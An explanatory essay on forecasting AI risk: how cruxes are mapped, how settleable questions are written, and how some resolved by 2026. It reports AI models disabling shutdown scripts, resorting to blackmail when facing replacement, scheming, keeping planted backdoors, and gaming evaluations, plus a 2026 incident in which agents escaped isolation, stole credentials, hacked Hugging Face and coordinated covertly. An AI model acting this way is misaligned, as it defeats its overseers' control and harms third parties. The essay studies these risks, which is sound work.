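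One of the most important questions is how likely the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computation is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Sempere gives two ways to make this precise. Forecasters could assume a median scenario for safety work, regulation and so on, which is easier to think about, but each of them would have a different scenario in mind. Or they could average over every scenario, which is better defined but harder. The two versions can give very different answers. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of careful development, with a 1% risk of copying, and a 10% chance of careless development, with a 40% risk, would answer about 1% on the first version and 4.9% on the second.

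A few entries include a reason for asking, and these are closest to being sub-claims. Sempere's list includes a question about self-driving cars because, if nobody can build one that drives as well as a person in all circumstances by some year, probably nobody can build an agent that destroys the world by then either. A reader can accept the forecast and still reject that inference, for instance because an AI might be superb at hacking and poor at driving. Most entries give no reason, so readers have to work out how, say, the number of new chip factories affects the risk.

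### Maps of arguments

The second step, listing what an answer depends on, is easier when the whole argument is laid out. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) separates several arguments for worrying about AI that people often conflate. One claims that a superintelligent AGI would act as if it were maximising some numerical measure of value, and that nobody can write down a measure that matches human values. A critic may reject the first claim and accept the second. The essay also urges researchers to state which problem their agenda addresses and what assumptions it needs to succeed.

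In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a map of key hypotheses about AI alignment (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”*, 2019). Each hypothesis is a yes-or-no question in a box, and arrows show which other hypotheses, dangers or research approaches an answer favours.

One box in Cottier and Shah's diagram contains the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals without limit. They thought this was a strong crux for whether people should fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and for whether safety needs something close to mathematical proof. Nearby boxes contain questions that could help settle it, such as whether such agents would have a worthwhile advantage over other systems, and whether a collection of specialised systems would beat one integrated system. Two people who disagree about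 the need for proof can trace the arrows back to the box where their disagreement starts.

The map doesn't show how much that box matters, because the arrows stand for loose evidential support and have no probabilities. It also leaves out premises that the safety community mostly accepts, so a skeptic's real objection may not appear on it. Cottier and Shah noted that nobody had yet formalised "goal-directed", which leaves one of their central boxes without an agreed test.

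The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project later built on this map. Its members included Cottier and Aryeh Englander, who afterwards asked LessWrong readers for their cruxes. They used modelling software in which a hypothesis can have a probability and contain a smaller model. Once the numbers are filled in, a user can change one input and see how much the estimated risk of catastrophe changes. The result still depends on who built the model, since a consideration they left out has no effect.

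Researchers can also start from a project and ask how it could reduce existential risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a worksheet on which they name the hazards their work would directly reduce, the contributing factors it would affect indirectly, and a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also tick boxes for weaknesses, such as resting on strong theoretical assumptions or depending heavily on reliable human supervision. A researcher who can't fill in the scenario may still be doing good science, but the results are unlikely to change anyone's estimate of existential risk.

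### Writing a question that somebody can settle

The Forecasting Research Institute's question writers worked from a template, which McCaslin and colleagues describe. It made the writer consider several versions of each interviewee's idea before choosing one. The writer compared them on

- how much of what mattered in the original idea the version captured, and how efficiently,
- likely false positives (cases that would count as a yes although the expert wouldn't have meant them),
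- likely false negatives (cases the expert meant that wouldn't count),
- how clear-cut and practical it would be to settle the question, and
- how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind.

The writer and a reviewer then chose which versions to use, and whoever had interviewed the expert had the final say. The team tried to stay close to the expert's idea while making the question easy to settle. They also tried to raise its value of information by changing thresholds or dropping conditions that made the answer too predictable. These aims can conflict, because a condition that makes a yes unlikely may be the reason the expert found the event alarming.

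The question about deceptive AI shows how a testable claim can allow false positives. The expert had imagined an AI system that did something bad or deceptive after deployment, with an analysis showing that it wasn't a mistake. The final question can resolve as yes in three ways, and only one requires damage, of at least $10,000. Another requires only that a top lab publicly report "deceptive" behaviour by one of its advanced systems. A company's own safety report could therefore resolve the question as yes even if nobody was harmed and the system was never released.

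Sometimes the finished question kept little of the original idea. One expert's warning sign was a lack of progress on public discussion and regulation of AI by 2030. The finished question omits regulation and asks whether private investment in AI exceeds $500 billion and is still growing fast, and whether fewer than 70% of people in the median country surveyed think AI has been mostly bad for society.

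For other ideas, the writers had a person judge the outcome. The question about whether advanced, strategically aware AI exists resolves yes if Joe Carlsmith, whose definition it uses, says he is at least 90% confident that it does. This keeps the meaning nearly intact, but forecasters then have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology.

### Questions written by language models

Language models can now do much of this writing. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave models with web access 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. The models proposed 14,073 questions and wrote rules for settling each one. Other models then checked whether each question was clear, possible to settle, and worth forecasting. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to be settled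 within about three months.

Most of the questions were well worded. An expert forecaster tried to settle 100 of them and found that three had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% of the questions are usable, compared with about 92% of questions written by people on Metaculus. Forecasters who rated another sample accepted 75%, dismissed 17% as trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

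Bosse and colleagues also tested a version of the second step, splitting a question into smaller ones before forecasting. This improved the models' Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) from 0.141 to 0.132, which is evidence that breaking questions down helps with events a few months away. It may help less when the question is about 2100 and nobody knows which smaller questions to ask.

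*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) starts from research papers, which is closer to what a researcher with an open question needs. Models extract claims that could prove false and turn them into yes-or-no questions. One model reviews each question as a critical expert, and another looks for edge cases, such as a loophole in the wording or a data source that might stop publishing. Another model rewrites or discards the questions that fail. For a paper on cybersecurity, the process cut 75 draft questions to 15, then five, then three. Across all his projects, Hillebrandt ended with 16 questions.

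Neither system assesses what an answer would imply about existential risk. Bosse and colleagues' questions are mostly about policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases. Hillebrandt's models favour questions whose outcome is uncertain and score them for importance, neglect and urgency, but an uncertain event can have no bearing on p(doom). It would be simple to add the institute's conditional forecasts to such a system. The models could draft several versions of each expert's idea, and the expert could then say how much the answer to each would change their p(doom).

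### An example: will AI systems seek power?

The question "Will power-seeking be an instrumentally convergent goal?" is about whether AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any aim. It contains at least four claims, and the fifth step of the procedure requires a prediction for each.

| Claim | What to observe | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| For most aims, the best plan involves gaining power or avoiding shutdown | Mathematical models of ideal agents | Proofs under realistic assumptions | Realistic settings where most aims don't favour power |
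| Trained models do this without prompting | Ordinary tasks with an opportunity to gain access or avoid shutdown | Models take the opportunity mainly when it helps the task | The behaviour vanishes once instructions are clear |
| More capable models do it more | The same test on weaker and stronger models | The rate rises with capability | The rate stays flat or falls |
| It survives corrective training | New tests after training against it | It returns in unfamiliar settings | It stays away even when models can't tell they are being tested |

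The theoretical claim has the firmest support. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a broad class of simplified environments, the best policy for most goals avoids being switched off and keeps many options open. In 2025 the philosopher Christian Tarsney concluded that the general idea has some truth but may predict little unless we know an agent's goals, because the agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. He thought it would predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Turner's theorem applies to perfect planners, and nobody has shown that training produces anything close to one. The other three claims could be true even if this one is false, since a model might copy power-seeking from the human writing it was trained on.

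Shutdown tests have been among the most informative tests of unprompted behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research had language models solve simple problems after warning them that a script might shut the computer down. Some models disabled the script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested complied once they were clearly instructed that the shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade reported that clearer instructions didn't stop every model from disabling the script.

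The first result was likely whether models wanted to keep running or were confused about which instruction took priority, so it did little to separate the two explanations. The reworded instructions could help more with that. Anthropic's tests in the same year had a similar weakness. Models from several companies resorted to blackmail in a fictional office when they faced replacement, but the scenario left them few other ways to protect their goals. None of these tests can measure how often a model would seek power during long, ordinary work in which no experimenter had planted an opportunity. Incidents outside controlled tests provide some evidence about this, but they lack a comparison group.

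One interviewee's warning sign was that agents trained in normal ways would commonly take mild power-seeking actions, such as giving deceptive answers or interfering with their operators. The institute's writing team never finished a question about this, apparently for lack of time. The power-seeking question it did finish is whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost over $5 million after it does one of seven things, such as hacking or taking control of a bank account on its own. The answer wouldn't be yes if a company saw such behaviour and kept the system running. Traders on Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* have put the chance at 66%, but their forecast depends partly on how responsible they expect developers to be.

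The evidence on capability is harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that more capable models were better at scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal against their developers' wishes. But a model can become better at scheming without becoming more inclined to do it. Developers also change their safety training from one generation to the next, so a change in how often models scheme may reflect the training rather than the models' capability. A cleaner test would be to train a series of models of increasing size in the same way, but few researchers outside the large companies can afford to do that.

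OpenAI and Apollo reported in 2025 that training models to reason about rules against covert behaviour made such behaviour much rarer in their tests but didn't eliminate it. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement. Anthropic had shown in 2024 that a hidden bad behaviour could survive standard safety training, but its researchers had planted that behaviour on purpose. Good behaviour after training is also ambiguous because a model that wanted power would have a motive to behave well while its developers could still change it, so both hypotheses predict the same thing. Distinguishing them would require evidence from settings the model doesn't recognise as tests, or from its internal workings.

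The four claims still leave out part of the original question. The experiments with trained models used only a few tasks and assigned goals. To test convergence, researchers would have to vary the goals widely and see whether power-seeking kept appearing.

### When the answerable question isn't the one that mattered

The institute's question about people losing access to important services shows this loss most clearly. The expert described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people "out of control of their own destiny", causing significant harm, and the response to it is inadequate. The finished question resolves yes if AI systems do any of five things in a single country by 2030.

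| What AI systems restrict | Threshold | The writers' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1% of the population loses access to assets for a year, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP are frozen for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Voting | 5% of voting-age citizens can't vote in a national election in a liberal democracy | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction |
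| Travel | More than 3% of residents for three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet | More than 10% of the population for three months, for all or part of it | None |
| Housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens face legal restrictions for a year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

The numbers make the question much easier to settle, and the comparisons show that the writers tried to set the bar above ordinary government practice. But the question no longer requires significant harm or an inadequate response. A government that used AI to block some legal websites for everyone could meet the internet rule. An automated licensing system in Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, could also count if it suspended 1,300 driving licences for three months. An AI system that wrongly stopped 4% of American voters from voting, over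 nine million people, would fall short of the voting threshold, though the expert would presumably have found that far more alarming than the other two cases.

Dropping a condition also changes how much a yes would shift someone's estimate. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 10% chance of a mass lockout with a poor response, which would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 40%. She also sees a 10% chance of a lockout with a good response, which would leave it at 10%. The expert's version of the question, which requires a poor response, is worth about 0.054 bits to her. The simplified version, which counts any mass lockout, is twice as likely to resolve yes, but a yes would raise her estimate only to 25%, and the question is worth 0.037 bits. If the response didn't affect her estimate, dropping the condition would have made the question more valuable. Removing a condition therefore helps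 only when it matters little to the person whose mind the answer should change.

Exact wording has not made forecasters agree, either. The institute's experts thought the event more than twice as likely as its superforecasters did. On Metaculus, 16 forecasters gave a 7.9% chance to *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, while a Manifold market with the same title stood at 34% after very little trading. Some of this is ordinary disagreement about the future, and the groups are small. But because there are five ways to reach a yes, forecasters may also be picturing quite different events.

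The writers could easily check the finished question by showing it to the expert who inspired it. The expert could say how much a yes to the original idea, and to the written version, would change their mind. A large difference would show that the writers had lost much of what made the idea informative. In the institute's process, the interviewer approved the wording on the expert's behalf.

### From questions to research priorities

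Groups of experts also prioritize long lists of questions, usually without calculating how valuable each answer would be. The best-established method comes from conservation science, where William Sutherland and colleagues published in 2006 a list of 100 ecological questions of high policy relevance to the UK. Researchers and people who use research had proposed about a thousand questions, which a workshop narrowed down.

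Later exercises followed similar rules. A good question must have a factual answer that doesn't depend on values, and a research team must be able to answer it with a realistic study. It should not be a broad topic, and "it all depends" should not be a possible answer. Yes-or-no questions are usually unsuitable, although forecasters need them. For example, "Which safety training methods keep working as models become more capable?" suits a research agenda, while "Will a method developed by 2027 still work on the leading model of 2030?" suits a forecasting platform.

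The Singapore Consensus, one of several such exercises in AI safety, came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It groups research topics under building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. It concentrates on work that rival companies and governments would all benefit from sharing. That makes agreement easier, but the topics on which experts strongly disagree, which contain the cruxes, are less likely to stand out. The consensus doesn't rank its topics by how much they would change anyone's view of the risk.

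In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security by importance and by how much progress extra effort could bring. These ratings are closer to what a funder needs than a value-of-information score, because they include the chance that the research succeeds. But they average opinions about broad areas, and a high rating doesn't show which result would change the rater's mind.

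The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which world leaders set in motion at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, also narrowed its scope after extensive consultation. It focuses on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where its writers thought careful analysis would be most useful because uncertainty is high. The consultation changed what one influential report covers, which is different from changing what laboratories study.

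Evidence that these exercises redirect research is thin. In 2008, conservation scientists drew up a global list of 100 questions. About ten years later, Tommaso Jucker and colleagues checked how much attention each had received. Some questions that experts still considered highly relevant, including ones about freshwater ecosystems and the effects of conservation measures, had few review articles about them. Others had many, but researchers might have studied those anyway.

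For AI, the Singapore Consensus and the 2025 survey record what experts thought important at one moment, before either could have affected a budget. A citation in a later grant call would be weak evidence of influence, because funders can cite a list to support plans they already had. A better test would use the survey's ratings to compare funding before and after publication for areas that just made the top of the ranking and areas that just missed it. If the ranking matters, funding should have grown faster for the first group, even though the specialists thought the two almost equally promising.

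## What became of the questions, and of people's views, by late 2026

Most of the questions that experts and forecasters chose between 2022 and 2024 have deadlines in 2030 or later, so few had answers by October 2026. Some events have met part of a question's conditions, and comparing them with the question's written rules shows how close it is to an answer. The platform or organisation responsible for the question still has to decide the answer.

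### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. On 8 July, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model got onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help with their tasks. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the company's production systems.

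The institute's question about power-seeking AI has a 2050 deadline and four conditions, none of which requires the incident to do measurable damage.

| Condition | July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The developers made the system themselves | OpenAI made both models | Yes |
| It cost at least $5 million to develop | The main model was "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" | Almost certainly |
| It did at least one of seven listed things on its own | The agents hacked another company and got round OpenAI's network controls | Probably |
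| The developers then tried to disable or destroy it | OpenAI took "initial containment measures" on 20 July | Unclear |

The comparison of scale comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The question's writers cited an estimate of $35 million for training the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

A strict judge might say that the third condition wasn't met, because OpenAI had set the models tasks that involved hacking and so they weren't acting on their own. But OpenAI calls the break-in unintended, and the tasks didn't include attacking Hugging Face.

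The last condition is harder to judge because cutting a model off from a network isn't the same as disabling it. If OpenAI retired the research model because of what it did, a moderator could reasonably answer yes. If it only fixed the test environment and kept using the model, the answer under the rules is probably no.

OpenAI's conduct in the preceding weeks shows how important that condition is. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after it crashed, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several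 warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

So in June the agents had already done something on the list, but the answer would still have been no because nobody tried to disable them. Anyone who plans to worry less if the answer is still no in 2050 would need to know how alert the developers had been.

The institute's participants said how they would react if such a shutdown happened at any time before 2050, but the timing would also matter. Someone who had expected a shutdown in the 2040s should react more strongly if it happened in 2026, because that would also be evidence that AI is progressing faster than she thought.

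METR, whose evaluations were the subject of the best shared crux, analysed the incident with Redwood Research, another research organisation. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of May and June rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. It thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored their work.

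This bears on instrumental convergence, since the agents gathered credentials, access and one another's help in pursuit of an unremarkable goal. It is weaker evidence about AI systems in ordinary use, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and the models lacked the safeguards it puts on its products.

The incident could also affect the institute's question about deceptive AI, which has a deadline of 2030. The answer is yes if a system from one of the top three laboratories does something its designers didn't intend, and an inquiry finds that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards them. OpenAI's report is an inquiry into unintended behaviour, but whether the agents' improvised message board amounted to deception is a matter of judgement. The rules do count passive concealment as deception.

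### Four other questions

The adversarial collaboration's question about METR resolves yes only if an evaluator finds three abilities by the end of 2030, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it.

The first ability is self-copying. An early version of METR's website described an AI that could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In July the agents shared tools and access with other agents that OpenAI started, which isn't copying. The second ability is acquiring resources, and the agents did obtain credentials and control of other people's machines. The third is resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment. The agents found a new route after OpenAI closed an earlier one, but nobody was trying to stop them during the break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in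 ended.

The incident therefore meets at most one of the three criteria, and an incident alone can't settle the question. But it does make a "no" in 2030 less reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that a "no" would comfort concerned people because years of progress would have passed without these abilities becoming apparent. After July, a "no" might mean only that some of the abilities had appeared but no evaluator had confirmed all three.

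The revenue question is whether income from deep learning will at least double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030, a pace that would mean about elevenfold growth in seven years. Some AI companies' sales have grown much faster than this, but the rules given by McCaslin and colleagues accept only figures from four named market research firms. One firm's figures are enough, so the answer could depend on how broadly that firm defines deep learning. The rules also don't make clear whether the two-year periods can overlap. If they can, slow growth in a single period, such as 2024 to 2026, would make the answer no. The answer can't be yes until the figures for 2030 are available.

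The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, decides the winner. In each trial, three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Those conversations lasted five minutes, so the result doesn't settle the bet, though it makes a win for Kurzweil more plausible.

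The remaining question has the nearest deadline, 30 June 2027. In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The answer is yes if the company publishes a statement that it has done so, or that it has very high confidence in its solution. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after its two leaders left. In its August 2026 report, the company described reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, as a common problem in training and evaluation. A declaration of success by next June would be a surprise, but the answer would be yes even if OpenAI made one without having solved the problem.

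One of the 75 interview questions is due in 2026, and it shows why some may never get an answer. An expert suggested watching for AI systems that help to build AI systems or start using tools to expand their own abilities. The writers turned this into three conditions, any two of which are enough:

- At least three review articles written solely by AI have appeared in journals in the top half by impact factor.
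- At least three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the writers of the most cited mechanical engineering articles of 2025 say they couldn't do their current research without AI.

Somebody would have to commission the survey, or establish that no human had contributed to the articles or apps. The expert's main concern was AI helping to build other AI, which none of the three conditions requires. The list also gives conflicting deadlines. For example, the question about whether young researchers will have a culture that favours alignment appears under 2027, but its text refers to 2030.

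Events have done more to answer some of the cruxes that people named informally. One respondent to Englander's call wanted to know whether agents built on language models would soon become useful. The July incident leaves little doubt that they can carry out long technical projects. We can't tell from this how the respondent's estimate changed, because the reply didn't give a p(doom) or explain how useful agents would affect it.

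### What the 2022 forecasts got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives better evidence about forecasters than any of these questions, because many of its short-term questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

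| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than a single result. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

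The experts weren't better forecasters in general. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

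An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. The superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most, while the crowd on Metaculus did much better. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. This suggests that some people learn from a wrong forecast about AI, while others keep expecting progress to slow down.

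The institute compared tournament participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The results therefore don't show that people who underestimated AI's progress have also underestimated its danger. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so the comparison could have missed a link between forecasting AI well and judging its risks. Still, a journalist or minister can't yet use these scores to decide whose p(doom) to trust.

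### Earlier dates, but not clearly higher risk

Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive seem to have moved more than estimates of the risk. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and its experts gave 9%. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports revised forecasts from a panel it now surveys repeatedly. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

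The superforecasters expected slower progress than the other group in 2022 and slightly faster progress in 2026, which fits the idea that they learned from the results. However, the two surveys had different members and definitions. The panel's definition required AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The change is therefore suggestive, but it can't be used to calculate how many years any one person's forecast moved.

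Public figures who changed their views have mostly described coming to expect advanced AI sooner. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had come to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. That July Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI might be years or decades away, when they had previously expected it to take decades or centuries.

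It is less clear whether Hinton's estimate of the risk has changed. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20%. Press reports presented this as an increase from the 10% he had given earlier, but when the interviewer asked whether his view had changed, he answered "not really".

Even within the institute's own studies, it is difficult to tell whether estimates changed because people changed their minds or because the question changed. Of the groups in the field, the skeptical superforecasters come closest to having estimated the risk several times, because eight of them took part in both of the institute's projects.

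| Date | People | Event by 2100 | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 11 skeptics | Existential catastrophe | 0.54% |
| May 2023 | The same 11 | Existential catastrophe | 0.46% |
| July 2023 | 8 superforecasters | Extinction | 0.25% |
| Early 2024 | 7 of those 8 | Extinction | 0.94% |

The skeptics' mean risk estimate almost halved between May and July 2023, although perhaps none of them became less worried. The July question left out the collapse of civilisation, and three of the 11 skeptics were missing from the smaller July group. One skeptic's estimate of 2% had accounted for 0.18 percentage points of the May mean. The later rise reflected a real change in views, but only among two people.

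Other changes in wording make a larger difference. During the adversarial collaboration, the institute also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1%, about eight times that group's figure for existential catastrophe. Comparing this answer with an answer about extinction from an earlier survey could therefore suggest a large change in views when there had been none.

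Larger groups provide even less evidence of how the same people's views changed over time. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 people in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times, but the median can change because different people answered, so it doesn't show whether any one researcher changed their mind.

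Nobody yet knows, either, whether people update as they predicted. The institute's proposal to survey participants again after 2030 would help, but by then they will have seen seven years of other news. A participant who said that a METR finding would raise her estimate from 20% to 25% might be at 10% because governments had acted, and she could still have been right about the effect of the finding.

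A fairer test would survey all participants shortly before and shortly after an event, then compare how their views changed. If conditional forecasts have any predictive value, worry should increase more among people who said the event would alarm them than among those who said it wouldn't matter. The July incident was a chance to do something like this for the question about power-seeking, but only if somebody had collected fresh estimates in June.

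### Who has used the questions

Forecasting platforms have hosted some of the questions but haven't changed how they choose their own. The series that McCaslin and colleagues set up on Metaculus opened in August 2024 and runs until 2100, so forecasters will wait a long time for most of their scores. By the time of their report, no public platform had ranked its questions by value of information or rewarded people for writing informative ones, though the institute had discussed such measures with Metaculus.

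Journalists have used the tournament to judge between experts. A Vox writer described how the AI researcher François Chollet and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had reached opposite but reasonable conclusions about the pace of AI progress, and saw the institute's work as one of the most promising ways for a less knowledgeable person to choose between them. The tournament can do this for claims about the next few years, such as theirs, but not yet for claims about extinction.

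The institute's clearest effect has been on a funder, Coefficient Giving. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the ceiling on most existing tests within a few years, and the institute concluded that progress on those tests wasn't a crux for the disagreement about AI's impact. The institute's chief executive says this helped inspire Coefficient Giving to offer grants for better tests, and the funder's public call cites the tournament. This is one of the few documented cases in which finding that a question was not a crux affected what people studied next.

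Its influence on governments is harder to check. The institute has given presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office, the American government's centre for AI standards and Britain's science department. It says it has advised senior US national security officials and that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies, but most of the details are confidential. When a critic objected that it isn't enough to say forecasts have informed policy, the chief executive agreed. The institute shares case studies with its funders and counts prominent citations as a public measure of its influence.

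The companies' safety policies come closest to using a crux in practice. Several developers have promised stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, so they have decided in advance how to respond to the result. METR went further on the early version of its website, arguing that a company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether to develop or release a model that brings a significant risk of global catastrophe.

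Events in July exposed a weakness in such arrangements, because a test that measures a dangerous ability can itself cause harm, especially when the developer has removed safeguards to get an accurate result. The policy also depends on somebody recognising the evidence. In June OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the evaluation and to the agents' message board, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the board's significance in early July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

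The institute's researchers admit that their forecasts often don't fit what decision-makers need. Its chief executive has written that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had hoped, and that one of the main problems is that it is hard to match conditional policy forecasts to officials' needs. Officials usually want to know how much a particular safeguard would reduce a risk. Prediction markets have no good way to answer that, and they give traders little reason to explain their forecasts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks a policymaker will find it much easier to rely on analysts who can describe how something would happen than on a number from a crowd recruited online.

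The chief executive thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research that sets out the reasons behind them, ideally from several experts who disagree. Such research often doesn't exist, and the institute is looking for ways to produce it.
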